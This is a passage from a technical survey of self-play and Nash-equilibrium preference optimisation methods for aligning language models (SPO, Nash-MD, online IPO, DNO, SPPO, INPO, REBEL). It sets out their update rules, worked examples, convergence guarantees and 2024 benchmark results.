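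A plain gradient step also favours different responses from the exact update. In the earlier three-response example, the policy was (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the win rates were 0.56 for $a$, 0.35 for $b$ and 0.59 for $c$. The exact SPO update raises $c$ relative to $a$, because $c$ wins more often. If the policy is a table of softmax scores, the gradient for each score is $\text{probability} \times (\text{win rate} - 0.5)$, which is +0.036 for $a$, −0.045 for $b$ and +0.009 for $c$. The gradient pushes $a$ up four times as hard as $c$ because the policy produces $a$ more often.

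Policy-gradient versions also keep $\alpha$ fixed, whereas the exact algorithm uses the weight $\beta/\eta_t$, which shrinks towards zero during training. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024) shows that if training converges with a fixed weight, the mixture is the equilibrium of a game with a slightly stronger penalty, $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, and the trained policy is only the best response to that mixture.

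The resulting error can be small. In the population with group shares of 45%, 30% and 25%, the equilibrium probabilities were 50%, 10% and 40%. With an even reference policy and a negligible KL penalty, a policy trained with $\alpha=0.125$ would settle at about 51.7%, 8.2% and 40.1%, and its strongest challenger would win 50.5% of the time. With $\alpha=0.5$, the strongest challenger would win 52.4% of the time. Munos and colleagues suggest reducing $\alpha$ during training to bring the method closer to the theory.

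### Mixing two models one token at a time

Sampling from the geometric mixture is difficult because its normalising constant is a sum over every possible response. Munos and colleagues therefore mix the models at each token. They run both models on the text so far, average their logits (the raw scores from which a model computes token probabilities) with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and sample the next token from the resulting distribution. This gives the opponent a separate normalising constant at each position, which depends on the tokens already chosen.

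This can produce a very different opponent. Suppose the current policy and the reference model both start a response with A half the time and B half the time. They assign the same probabilities to every token after A, but differ at ten positions after B. Each of these positions has two possible tokens, and the current policy gives the first a 90% probability while the reference gives it 10%.

With $\alpha=0.5$, the whole-response mixture begins with A 99.4% of the time, because every continuation of B is improbable under at least one of the models. The token-by-token mixture depends only on the next-token probabilities, so it begins with A half the time. Even with $\alpha=0.125$, the whole-response mixture begins with A 88% of the time.

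Munos and colleagues left the analysis of this difference to future work. It matters for the theory because the convergence proof for Nash-MD and the result about fixed mixing weights both assume the whole-response mixture.

Token-level mixing is also slow, since every new token requires running two models. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* leaves Nash-MD out of its language-model experiments for this reason. The estimated compute was on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration.

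### Nash-EMA-PG

Nash-EMA-PG uses the same gradient with a different opponent, a network whose parameters are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's past parameters. In the usual recursive form, this is

$$\bar\theta_t=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_t+\alpha\,\bar\theta_{t-1}$$

With $\alpha=0.999$, most of the average comes from roughly the last thousand steps. (The formula that Munos and colleagues print has the initial parameters in place of $\bar\theta_{t-1}$, although they describe the average as recursive.)

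The idea of averaging past policies comes from fictitious play, in which each player responds to the mixture of everything its opponent has played so far. Fictitious play averages the policies' probabilities, but averaging parameters in a table of softmax scores averages their log-probabilities. If one of two past policies almost always gives a certain response and the other almost never does, an equal mixture gives it about half the time, but the parameter average may give it much more or less often. For a deep network, no general formula describes how averaging parameters changes the probabilities. Munos and colleagues relied on earlier deep-learning work in which averaged parameters had served as a reasonable approximation.

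### Practical SPO

The practical version of SPO, from Swamy and colleagues, changes only the reward in an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy generates a trajectory, a complete sequence of states and actions. The trajectory's reward is its win rate against a queue of 10 to 100 recent trajectories. The method divides this reward equally among the trajectory's steps and passes it to PPO or to soft actor-critic, a similar algorithm for continuous actions. The new trajectory then replaces the oldest one in the queue.

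The queue averages over several opponents, which makes the reward less noisy than a single comparison, but those opponents come from slightly older policies. PPO also only roughly follows the exact update. Swamy and colleagues point out that the natural policy gradient, which corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the policy, reproduces the exact update for certain kinds of policy. PPO approximates that method.

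The queue suits the simulated movement tasks on which Swamy and colleagues tested SPO, but it would not work for language models, because a response to one prompt can't serve as an opponent for a response to another. A language model would have to generate several responses to each prompt for the annotator to compare.

One of their experiments illustrates the difference between average and last iterates. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with cyclic preferences, under which each final position loses to positions a little further round a circle. The equilibrium spreads the robot's final positions evenly around that circle. During training, the robot swept out full circles, so the average of its policies appeared to match the equilibrium while the individual policies kept changing. The practical algorithm returns whichever single policy does best on validation data, and the proof does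 not cover that policy.

SPO learned at least as fast as a continually updated reward model when a true reward determined the preferences. With randomly flipped preferences, it matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages noise over many comparisons, and SPO has no such model.

### Online IPO and IPO-MD

Online IPO reaches the policy gradient from a different starting point. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an offline method like DPO with a squared loss in place of the logistic one. For a pair of responses, let

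$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}$$

This measures how much training has shifted the policy towards $y$ and away from $y'$. If $p$ is the preference for $y$, either a probability or a verdict of 1 or 0, then up to a constant the IPO loss is

$$\Big(h-\frac{p-\frac12}{\beta}\Big)^2$$

On a fixed dataset, this loss trains the policy to beat whatever policy generated the data. Calandriello and colleagues keep the loss but sample both responses from the current policy at every step, treating each pair as fixed data when they compute the gradient. They prove that the average gradient then points in the same direction as the self-play gradient in the regularised game, and that training can converge only to that game's equilibrium.

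*Proximal Point* shows that the match also holds for each individual sample, which follows from differentiating the loss:

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)\Big(p-\tfrac12-\beta h\Big)$$

A gradient descent step on the loss is a REINFORCE step on both responses at once. The score of $y$ is $p-\frac12$, and that of $y'$ is its negative, $(1-p)-\frac12$. Each response is also penalised by its own KL term minus the other response's.

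A baseline that uses the remaining members of a group, here a group of two, is called a leave-one-out baseline. It reduces noise without changing the average gradient because the two responses are independent samples. The remaining differences are the factor $2/\beta$ and a clipping step, which *Proximal Point* applies to the final bracket to limit extreme values.

The equivalence depends on the squared loss. Calandriello and colleagues show that online DPO, which uses the same sampling with the DPO loss, generally converges to a different solution. With only two possible responses, for example, it converges to the game's equilibrium only if annotators are indifferent between them. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the standard RLHF solution is one of online DPO's stationary points.

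IPO-MD combines the IPO loss with Nash-MD's sampling idea. It samples both responses from the geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, whereas Nash-MD-PG samples only the opponent's response from that mixture. With whole-response mixing, the two methods have the same fixed point but different gradients away from it. The formula for IPO-MD's gradient in Calandriello et al. omits a term from the mixture's normalising constant, but this doesn't affect the fixed point. In practice, IPO-MD also mixes token by token.

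### The summarisation experiments

The early language-model tests of these methods all used summarisation tasks and models that were small by current standards. Munos and colleagues trained a T5X-Large policy (770 million parameters) for 10,000 steps. Their annotator was a 3-billion-parameter preference model trained on 92,820 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. PaLM 2 Large, a Google model from 2023, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each match, with an error of at most 2.3 percentage points. The RLHF baseline used a reward model of the same size as the preference model.

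| Mixing weight $\alpha$ | Win rate against RLHF | Win rate against self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | – |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 (fixed reference) | 14.8% | 21.1% |

Playing mainly against the reference worked badly. The model with $\alpha=1$ beat the starting model 94.3% of the time but lost to almost everything else. Munos and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to one opponent. It may also have stopped getting useful feedback once it won nearly every comparison.

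The evidence that 0.125 is better than self-play is weaker. The results dip at 0.25 and rise again at 0.375 by more than judging error explains, so some of the differences probably reflect variation between training runs. The Nash-EMA-PG models at best roughly matched RLHF, which fits the concern about averaging parameters.

The result also depended on the judge. Self-play scored 74.1% against RLHF under the preference model used in training, with the KL penalty included, but 48.9% when PaLM 2 was the judge. Some advantage under the training preference model was expected, because self-play had optimised it directly and RLHF had not.

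Calandriello and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same model sizes, using news articles as prompts and training each method three times for up to 30,000 steps. With PaLM 2 again as the judge, online IPO won 62.1% of the time against Nash-MD-PG, 60.8% against online DPO and 79.1% against a policy-gradient RLHF baseline. Online IPO and IPO-MD were nearly tied, at 51.5% to 48.5%, so mixing in the reference policy gave no measurable benefit here.

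The margin over RLHF comes partly from the set-up. Calandriello and colleagues kept the RLHF model fixed and, for every other method, chose the settings and checkpoint that did best against it.

Their settings also reveal a gap between the theory and the trained model. The best online IPO run used $\beta=1$. At that regularization strength, the equilibrium policy's odds between any two responses differ from the reference policy's by a factor of at most $e\approx2.7$, because win rates lie between 0 and 1. A policy this close to the reference can improve on its win rate by at most 24.5 percentage points, regardless of the opponent or judge.

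The equilibrium could therefore beat the RLHF baseline 79.1% of the time only if the starting model already beat it more than half the time. In the experiment by Munos and colleagues, the starting model beat a similar baseline 1% of the time, so the trained policy was almost certainly far from the equilibrium of the game as written. Code that averages log-probabilities over tokens could explain this, since it would make the penalty much weaker for long responses.

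The ranking of the losses has not held up either. In *Proximal Point*'s experiments with Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, online DPO beat online IPO 52.8% to 47.2%, so sharing a fixed point with the preference game doesn't guarantee a loss a higher win rate. The result doesn't establish which loss is better in general, because the task and judge were different and the training adjusted only small add-on matrices.

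### Do faithful versions need two timescales?

Rosset and colleagues argue that faithful implementations of SPO and Nash-MD usually need updates on two timescales. An inner loop trains the policy towards the current target while the reward stays fixed, and an outer loop then updates the reward to match the new policy. Using two loops adds hyperparameters and can make training unstable. Merging them brings back the problem with PPO-style training, where the policy, reward and learned baseline all change at once.

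Online IPO avoids much of this. It trains only one network, in a single loop, and needs no learned baseline because the other response in each pair provides one. The preference model stays fixed, and the win-rate reward keeps up with the policy because every opponent is a fresh sample. The objection is therefore too strong as a claim about what any practical method must contain.

But the reward still changes during training, which limits what anyone has proved about a single loop. *Proximal Point* proves that online IPO's final policy converges for a general class of parameterised policies if $\beta m\ge G^2$, where $G$ bounds how fast the policy can change with its parameters and $m$ measures how strong the gradient is when the policy is exploitable. The KL penalty must therefore be strong enough to outweigh the effect of a changing opponent. If the gradients are noisy, the proof also requires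 batches that grow during training.

The condition may be an artefact of the proof, but some evidence suggests a real problem. In a synthetic preference game, the exploitability of online IPO rose and fell during training. Nash Prox, a variant that also penalises moving away from a slowly updated copy of the policy, did better in that game and beat online IPO 56.3% of the time on Gemma-3-4B. The slowly updated copy is a mild form of second timescale, so Rosset and colleagues may have been right that separating the timescales helps, even if a method can run without it.

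The objection that sampling takes a lot of compute also holds. A full run by Calandriello and colleagues, with 32 prompts per step and two responses per prompt, needed about 1.9 million fresh responses. With a 770-million-parameter model, the run took roughly a day and a half on 16 Google TPU chips.

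## Can each update be solved as a regression on sampled responses?

A policy-gradient step covers only a small part of the distance to the update target. The alternative is to sample a large batch of responses, hold their win rates fixed, and train the network until it matches the update target on that batch. Each round is then an ordinary supervised regression that fits the network's outputs to known values. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), REBEL, SPPO and INPO, all from 2024, use this approach.

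### Fitting differences between responses

DNO, from Rosset and colleagues, starts from the exact SPO update. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r_t(y)=\eta\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}+\eta\log Z_t$$

The change in a response's log-probability therefore reveals its win rate, up to a constant. For any candidate policy $\pi$, putting $\pi$ in place of $\pi_{t+1}$ on the right-hand side defines an implicit reward, the reward for which $\pi$ would be the exact update. DNO trains $\pi$ until this implicit reward agrees with the actual win rates. (Rosset and colleagues print $Z_t$ where $\log Z_t$ belongs. The slip is harmless, because the term cancels in the next step.)

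To remove $Z_t$, DNO borrows DPO's trick and compares two responses to the same prompt:

$$\Delta_\pi=\eta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)}-\eta\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)},\qquad \Delta^\star=r_t(y_1)-r_t(y_2)$$

It then passes both differences through the logistic function $\sigma$ and minimises the cross-entropy between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DNO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\Delta^\star)\log\sigma(\Delta_\pi)+\sigma(-\Delta^\star)\log\sigma(-\Delta_\pi)\big]$$

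Cross-entropy is lowest when the two probabilities match, which happens when $\Delta_\pi=\Delta^\star$. A policy that satisfies this equality for every pair must be the update target, because the differences fix the ratios between all the policy's probabilities, which sum to one.

In the earlier three-response cycle, $a$ had a win rate of 0.56 and $b$ had 0.35, with $\eta=0.5$. The difference is 0.21, so training should raise the log-odds of $a$ over $b$ by $0.21/0.5=0.42$. The cross-entropy target is $\sigma(0.21)\approx0.55$, although annotators prefer $a$ to $b$ 80% of the time. DNO uses the same logistic function as the Bradley–Terry model but doesn't assume this function describes anyone's preferences.

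*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) fits the same kind of difference with a squared loss, $(\Delta_\pi-\Delta^\star)^2$. The method is designed for an ordinary reward, but the paper also describes a version for general preferences. This version samples a third response from the current policy, asks the annotator to compare each of $y_1$ and $y_2$ with it, and uses the difference between the two verdicts as the target.

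Regression also averages out much of the noise in single verdicts, because the log-ratio that the network fits, unlike the update target, is linear in the win rate. A squared loss is lowest at the average of its noisy targets, so enough yes-or-no verdicts will give the right answer. Cross-entropy is slightly biased, and with one verdict per response against separate opponents, it would make the fitted difference in the example about 7% too small. However, a network rarely sees the same long response twice, so this averaging depends on the network treating similar responses alike.

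The correct difference for a pair also doesn't depend on where the two responses came from. Unlike PPO, DNO can therefore keep training on a stored batch as the policy changes, and the batch can include responses from a stronger model. Only the opposing responses that define the win rate have to come from $\pi_t$.

### What the guarantees demand of a neural network

One of DNO's two guarantees, described earlier, is that each update beats its predecessor by at least a KL term. This guarantee applies only to exact updates, but Rosset and colleagues expect close enough approximations to improve as well.

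We can measure the error in the fitted policy by its total variation distance from the exact update, which is the largest difference in probability that the two policies give to any set of responses. The error lowers the win rate by at most this distance times the spread between the highest and lowest win rates. In the three-response example, the exact update gains 1.8 percentage points and the spread is 0.24, so only an error of at least 0.074 could cancel the gain. That is nearly as large as the 0.082 the whole update moved the policy, so a fairly rough fit would still improve the win rate here.

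The other guarantee bounds the error itself. If $N$ is the number of sampled pairs and $\pi^\star_{t+1}$ is the update target, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_{t+1},\pi^\star_{t+1}\big)^2\Big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{C_t\,R_{\max}^2\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network can represent, $C_t$ is the coverage coefficient, and $R_{\max}$ is an assumed limit on how far any log-probability can move in a round. Halving the distance takes four times as many pairs.

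The theorem covers one round at a time and assumes exact win rates and a regression solved to its minimum. Rosset and colleagues expect the errors of successive rounds to add to the bound for exact SPO, but they don't prove it.

Its main condition is realisability, meaning that the network must be able to represent the exact update from any policy that training might reach, with a single setting of the weights that reweights every possible response correctly. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe the exact update token by token. It changes each token's log-probability in proportion to the change in a value function, which measures how well the response can be expected to do from that point on. The updated network must therefore predict, partway through a response, how the annotator will judge the finished answer. A large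 network can probably do this roughly, but nobody can check that it does so for every response.

The size of $\log|\Pi|$ is also a problem. For a network with 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, it is about 78 billion. Taken literally, the bound therefore gives no useful guarantee until $N$ reaches tens of billions of pairs, whereas a round of training typically uses tens of thousands. Rosset and colleagues note that similar results could apply to infinite policy classes, and networks usually generalise far better than their parameter count suggests. Still, the theorem is more useful for showing what the error depends on than for estimating its size.

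$C_t$ measures coverage as the fitting error on responses from the target and learned policies, divided by the fitting error on the training responses. It is large if the network fits the sampled responses well but is wrong about responses outside the batch that the update target favours.

Samples from the current policy $\pi_t$ cover small updates well, but may include almost none of the responses that a large update would favour. A policy's average win rate against itself is one half, which implies that $Z_t\ge e^{1/(2\eta)}$, so the exact update can multiply a response's probability by at most $e^{1/(2\eta)}$. This bound is about 2.7 for $\eta=0.5$, but $e^{100}$ for $\eta=0.005$, a value from the INPO experiments.

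Gao and colleagues criticise earlier work, including DNO, for assuming a regression that is accurate on every response. This is fair about the improvement guarantee, but less so about the theorem above, which bounds an average error. Their own theorem has a weaker condition. It assumes only that the mean squared error stays below some $\epsilon$ on new data drawn the same way as the training data. With a fixed reward, at least one of the $T$ policies then comes within the order of

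$$\sqrt{\frac1T}+\sqrt{C\epsilon}$$

of the reward of any comparison policy, where $C$ is the largest ratio between the comparison policy's probability for a response and the sampling policy's.

This result covers a whole run, and Gao and colleagues extend the analysis to general preferences. The network no longer has to represent the exact update, but if it fits the update poorly, more rounds won't remove the error.

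### Replacing the normalising constant with a fixed number

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), from Wu and colleagues, has almost the same name as SPO, but the two teams worked independently. It fits the log-ratio of each response separately instead of taking differences, so the normalising constant doesn't cancel. The exact version of its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\frac{r_t(y)}{\eta}+\log Z_t\right)^2\right]$$

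In practice, Wu and colleagues replace $\log Z_t$ with $1/(2\eta)$ and the true win rate with an estimate $\hat r_t$ from the sampled responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\frac{\hat r_t(y)-\frac12}{\eta}\right)^2\right]$$

Responses that win more than half the time should become more likely, and the rest less likely. (Wu and colleagues multiply the win rate by $\eta$ instead of dividing, so their setting of 1,000 is 0.001 here. Gao and colleagues also multiply.)

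Wu and colleagues derive the constant by assuming that a fair coin decides every comparison between two responses, so each response's win rate approaches one half as the number of responses grows. Since $Z_t\ge e^{1/(2\eta)}$, SPPO always uses the smallest value that $\log Z_t$ can take. This value is exact only when all responses have the same win rate, in which case there is nothing to learn.

For small updates, this hardly matters. In the three-response example with $\eta=0.5$, the SPPO targets describe probabilities that add up to 1.018 instead of 1. With the experimental setting of $\eta=0.001$, the gap is enormous:

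| Response | Current probability | Win rate | Exact multiplier | SPPO's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.6 | 0.56 | $e^{-28}$ | $e^{60}$ |
| $b$ | 0.3 | 0.35 | $e^{-238}$ | $e^{-150}$ |
| $c$ | 0.1 | 0.59 | 10 | $e^{90}$ |

The exact update moves almost all the probability to $c$. The SPPO loss instead pushes both $a$ and $c$ towards probabilities far above one, which no policy can reach. The gaps between responses are still correct, so a loss based on differences wouldn't have this problem. Wu and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, calculating that the constant at this setting should be close to 1,000 rather than 500 if annotators rank all the responses in a strict order.

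SPPO probably works anyway because training stops long before the network gets near these targets. Each round makes one pass over about 20,000 prompts in batches of 64, or roughly 310 updates. At the start of a round, the gradient of the loss is proportional to the self-play policy gradient, with the win rate minus one half as the score. If the responses are unselected samples from the current policy, replacing one half with any other constant would give the same gradient on average. Wu and colleagues describe SPPO as a "semi-online" policy-gradient method, which samples at the start of each round instead of at every step.

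They also argue that separate targets are preferable because, with only one pair per prompt, training can satisfy a difference-based loss by lowering the probabilities of both responses, as long as the loser's falls further. SPPO explicitly trains the winner to become more likely.

The convergence theorem for SPPO applies to the loss with the exact $Z_t$. If the network can represent every update and $\eta$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, the duality gap of the average policy shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. The experiments ran three rounds at a fixed $\eta=0.001$. With that setting, the win rate that the inequality behind the theorem guarantees for the average policy against its strongest opponent is at most 0.05%.

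To estimate win rates, Wu and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt, compared them all with one another, and trained on the two with the highest and lowest scores. They also tried estimating win rates from those two alone. The final score on their main benchmark barely changed (28.3% against 28.5%), so precise win rates seem to have mattered little. The simpler estimate didn't reduce the number of annotator calls, though, because choosing the two responses still required ranking all five.

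### Learning from single verdicts

Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO) avoids estimating win rates for individual responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, apply ordinary mirror descent to the regularised game, which starts each update from the same blend $\tilde\pi_t$ as Nash-MD but uses win rates against $\pi_t$. For two responses, let

$$h_t(y,y')=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\tilde\pi_t(y)}-\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\tilde\pi_t(y')}$$

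The exact update satisfies $h_t(y,y')=(r_t(y)-r_t(y'))/\eta$. INPO replaces the right-hand side with a constant and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_t(y^+,y^-)-\frac{1}{2\eta}\right)^2\right]$$

where the current policy writes both responses and a single verdict decides which is $y^+$. Every winner has the same target margin over its loser, yet Zhang and colleagues prove that the minimum is the exact update.

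The three-response cycle shows how this can be true. Leave out the reference policy and keep $\eta=0.5$. Each response beats the next 80% of the time, so the average target for its log-odds is $(0.8-0.5)/0.5=0.6$. No policy can raise $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$ by 0.6 each, because the three changes must sum to zero. The regression has to compromise, and it gives more weight to the pairs that the current policy produces more often:

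| Pair | Average target | Fitted change in log-odds | Win-rate difference divided by $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ over $b$ | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| $b$ over $c$ | 0.60 | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| $c$ over $a$ | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The compromise matches the exact update because each response is paired with opponents in proportion to how often the policy generates them. If the three pairs appeared equally often, the best fit would leave the policy unchanged. DNO would still find the correct update from those pairs, since its targets already contain the win rates against the current policy.

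Zhang and colleagues say that sampling both responses from the current policy is crucial to the equivalence. In their experiments, however, they sample eight responses, run a knockout tournament to find the best and the worst, and train on those two. This selection changes how often any two responses are paired, so the proof no longer applies.

With $\beta=0$, INPO has the same loss as IPO with the current policy as its reference. Unlike online IPO, INPO makes many updates on one batch before moving the reference.

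For exact updates, the duality gap of INPO's average policy shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. Zhang and colleagues also prove a result for the last iterate, with steps that shrink over time:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star_\beta\,\|\,\pi_T)\le\frac{32\,K^2}{\beta^2(T+1)}$$

$K$ is at least 1 and depends on how far the policies can drift from the reference. The experiments used three rounds with a fixed $\eta=0.005$ and $\beta=\eta/3$. Even with the prescribed step sizes, the bound for that $\beta$ would be about 2.9 million, which is too large to guarantee anything about the trained model.

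### What each method leaves out

| Method | What the network fits | Departure from the exact update | Annotator calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNO in theory | Differences between win rates | None, if the win rates are exact and the fit is perfect | Unlimited for exact win rates |
| REBEL | Differences between rewards | A fixed reward replaces the win rate in its experiments | One reward score per response, or two comparisons per pair in the preference version |
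| SPPO | Each response's estimated win rate | A fixed number replaces $\log Z_t$ | 10 for five responses |
| INPO | The same margin for every winner over its loser | Correct on average for unselected pairs, but the experiments select pairs | 1 per pair in theory, 11 for eight responses in the experiments |

Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 calls, while the tournament takes 11 and a reward model needs only eight scores. The difference grows with the number of responses. The practical version of DNO also estimates win rates from samples, then keeps pairs with a clear winner and trains on them with the DPO loss.

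Researchers working on competing methods have used these omissions to classify one another's work. Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both classify practical DNO as a form of iterative DPO, meaning DPO repeated on new samples. Wu and colleagues consider the preference version of REBEL similar to SPPO except in how it treats $Z_t$. Zhang and colleagues describe SPPO's win-rate estimates as heuristic. New variants still build on SPPO, such as *S-SPPO* (2026), which adds a form of semantic calibration.

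### The 2024 results

The main benchmark for these methods was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares its own answers to 805 prompts with those of the model being tested. The scores below are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's bias toward longer answers. The models and the judge are now well out of date.

Wu and colleagues used PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model, as the annotator. Over three rounds, SPPO raised Mistral-7B-Instruct from 17.1% to 28.5%. In the same setup, iterative DPO peaked at 24.2% and iterative IPO at 23.8% before both declined.

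When PairRM itself was the judge, however, the final IPO model beat the final SPPO model. Wu and colleagues suggest that IPO exploited PairRM's preference for long answers, and its answers were about 28% longer. They may well be right, but SPPO's advantage then appeared under a different judge, not under the preference function it was supposed to optimise.

Zhang and colleagues compared INPO with their own runs of iterative DPO and SPPO, from two starting models:

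| Model | From a supervised Llama-3-8B | From Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 28.5% | 35.4% |
| SPPO | 32.8% | 39.2% |
| INPO | 42.6% | 41.8% |

INPO's lead over SPPO shrinks from 9.8 points to 2.6 with the stronger starting model, which had already undergone preference training. Zhang and colleagues tried five values of $\eta$ for INPO and implemented SPPO from its official code, so tuning may explain part of the difference. With the supervised starting model, removing the reference-policy penalty lowered INPO's score by only one point, to 41.6%, so most of its advantage must have come from something other than the regularisation behind its proof of last-iterate convergence.

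REBEL's experiments used ordinary reward models. On a summarisation task with 2.8-billion-parameter models, its summaries beat human-written ones 70.2% of the time according to GPT-4, compared with 67.4% for PPO and 63.1% for iterative DPO. With 6.9-billion-parameter models, REBEL's win rate was 78.1%, against a published 77.6% for PPO, a difference well within the noise.

Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, REBEL scored 48.3%, 50.0% and 49.7% on AlpacaEval after one, two and three rounds. Its score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder questions, fell from 34.5% after one round to 30.0% after three. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training prompts. More rounds of a regression-based update therefore don't reliably improve the model further, even when the reward stays fixed.

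The baseline in that experiment, a single round of DPO trained on the same data as REBEL's first round, scored 44.9%. This is higher than SPPO or INPO scored from the same starting model, although DPO isn't designed to find an equilibrium. The reward model, ArmoRM, had 8 billion parameters, and its preferences may have been closer to the judge's than those of the annotators in the other studies. The prompts and training settings also differed. Scores across these papers are therefore weak evidence of which regression is closest to the exact update, since the choice of annotator may matter more than the choice of loss.

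## How much of Direct Nash Optimization survives in its practical version?

DNO's regression needs the win rate of each sampled response against the current policy, which an annotator can only estimate. Rosset and colleagues therefore wrote a second algorithm, DNO-Prct, and used it for all their experiments. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues later rebuilt DNO-Prct from the published description and tested it on two other models in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026).

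### One round of training

With the original settings, a round of DNO-Prct works as follows:

1. The current policy (the "student") writes five responses to each prompt.
2. A stronger "teacher" model, GPT-4 Turbo, supplies a sixth response.
3. An annotator, also GPT-4 Turbo, sees all six side by side and scores each from 0 to 6. The rubric awards points for qualities such as relevance, correctness and concision.
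4. A filter keeps pairs with a large score gap. The winner must score at least 5 and the loser at least two points less, or one point less if the student wrote the winner.
5. Some earlier pairs return to the training data: up to 30% of those from the previous round, 15% from the round before that, and so on.
6. The student trains on these pairs for at most one pass with the DPO loss, using its own state at the start of the round as the reference policy.

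After the last round, the algorithm returns whichever policy did best on validation data.

Scoring six responses to a prompt takes one call to the annotator, while comparing every pair takes 15. For 60,000 prompts, the totals are 60,000 and 900,000 calls.

### Hard labels in place of soft targets

The DNO loss trains the policy to predict $\sigma(\Delta^\star)$, where $\Delta^\star$ is the difference between two win rates. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, this target can't exceed $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$. The DPO loss in DNO-Prct sets the target to 1 for every pair.

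Rosset and colleagues justify this by rescaling. Multiplying the win rates and $\eta$ by the same constant $c$ leaves the update target unchanged, because the update depends only on their ratio. The label becomes $\sigma(c\,\Delta^\star)$, which approaches 1 as $c$ grows. To reach a label of 0.99, a win-rate gap of 0.8 needs a $c$ of about 5.7, while a gap of 0.2 needs about 23.

A large $c$ makes the regression less accurate. The logistic function is almost flat where its output is near 1, so a small error in the predicted probability can correspond to a large error in the policy. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to log-odds of 4.6 and 6.9. DNO-Prct therefore keeps only pairs with a large gap, so that $c$ can stay moderate.

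Rounding 0.99 up to 1 still changes the problem. The coefficient in the DPO loss, which corresponds to $c\eta$, was 0.1 or 0.05 in most of the original experiments and 0.1 in the re-implementation. With a coefficient of 0.1 and a label of 0.99, the loss would reach its minimum when the winner's log-odds over the loser had risen by $4.6/0.1=46$, whereas with a label of 1 it has no minimum and keeps falling as the log-odds increase.

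Wu and colleagues compare several losses under hard labels and find that IPO and SPPO still have finite targets, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. In DNO-Prct, the learning rate and the number of updates therefore help determine how far the policy moves. That may be why win rates differed by 5 to 10 percentage points between the two learning rates Tsai and colleagues tried.

Hard labels also discard the size of the gap. At the start of a round, the DNO loss weights a pair in proportion to $\sigma(\Delta^\star)-\tfrac12$, which is 0.05 for a gap of 0.2 and 0.19 for a gap of 0.8. The DPO loss gives both pairs the same weight, 0.5.

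Nobody has tested the rescaling argument directly. Tsai and colleagues suggest varying the DPO coefficient while holding the score gap fixed, but neither study did this.

### Rubric scores in place of win rates

The algorithm as written ranks the six responses by how many of the others each one beats. The experiments used rubric scores instead, and a score gap is a poor guide to a win-rate gap. Suppose a higher-scoring response always wins. If the scores are 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the top two responses are two points apart and have win rates of 100% and 80%. If the scores are 6, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4, the best and worst responses are also two points apart, but their win rates are 100% and 0%. Both pairs pass the filter and receive the same label.

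The scores may also lose the pairwise information that makes this a game. In the earlier three-response cycle, annotators usually preferred $b$ to $c$, but $c$ had the higher win rate because it beat $a$, the policy's favourite. DNO would therefore raise $c$ relative to $b$. An annotator who scored each response purely on its own merits would supply a fixed reward, which can't express a cycle.

GPT-4's scores may not be very independent of each other, since it sees all six responses together. Rosset and colleagues call GPT-4 a "best-effort general preference model" for this reason. During their main run, the teacher's average score fell from 4.99 to 4.59 as the student improved, although its responses were fixed in advance. Tsai and colleagues saw a similar fall. GPT-4 scoring the responses relative to each other could explain this, but each round used different prompts, so the later ones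 may have been harder.

The absolute threshold also means that a prompt contributes no pairs if none of its responses scores 5 or more, even when some are clearly better than others. The student may therefore learn least from the hardest prompts.

### Other departures from the theory

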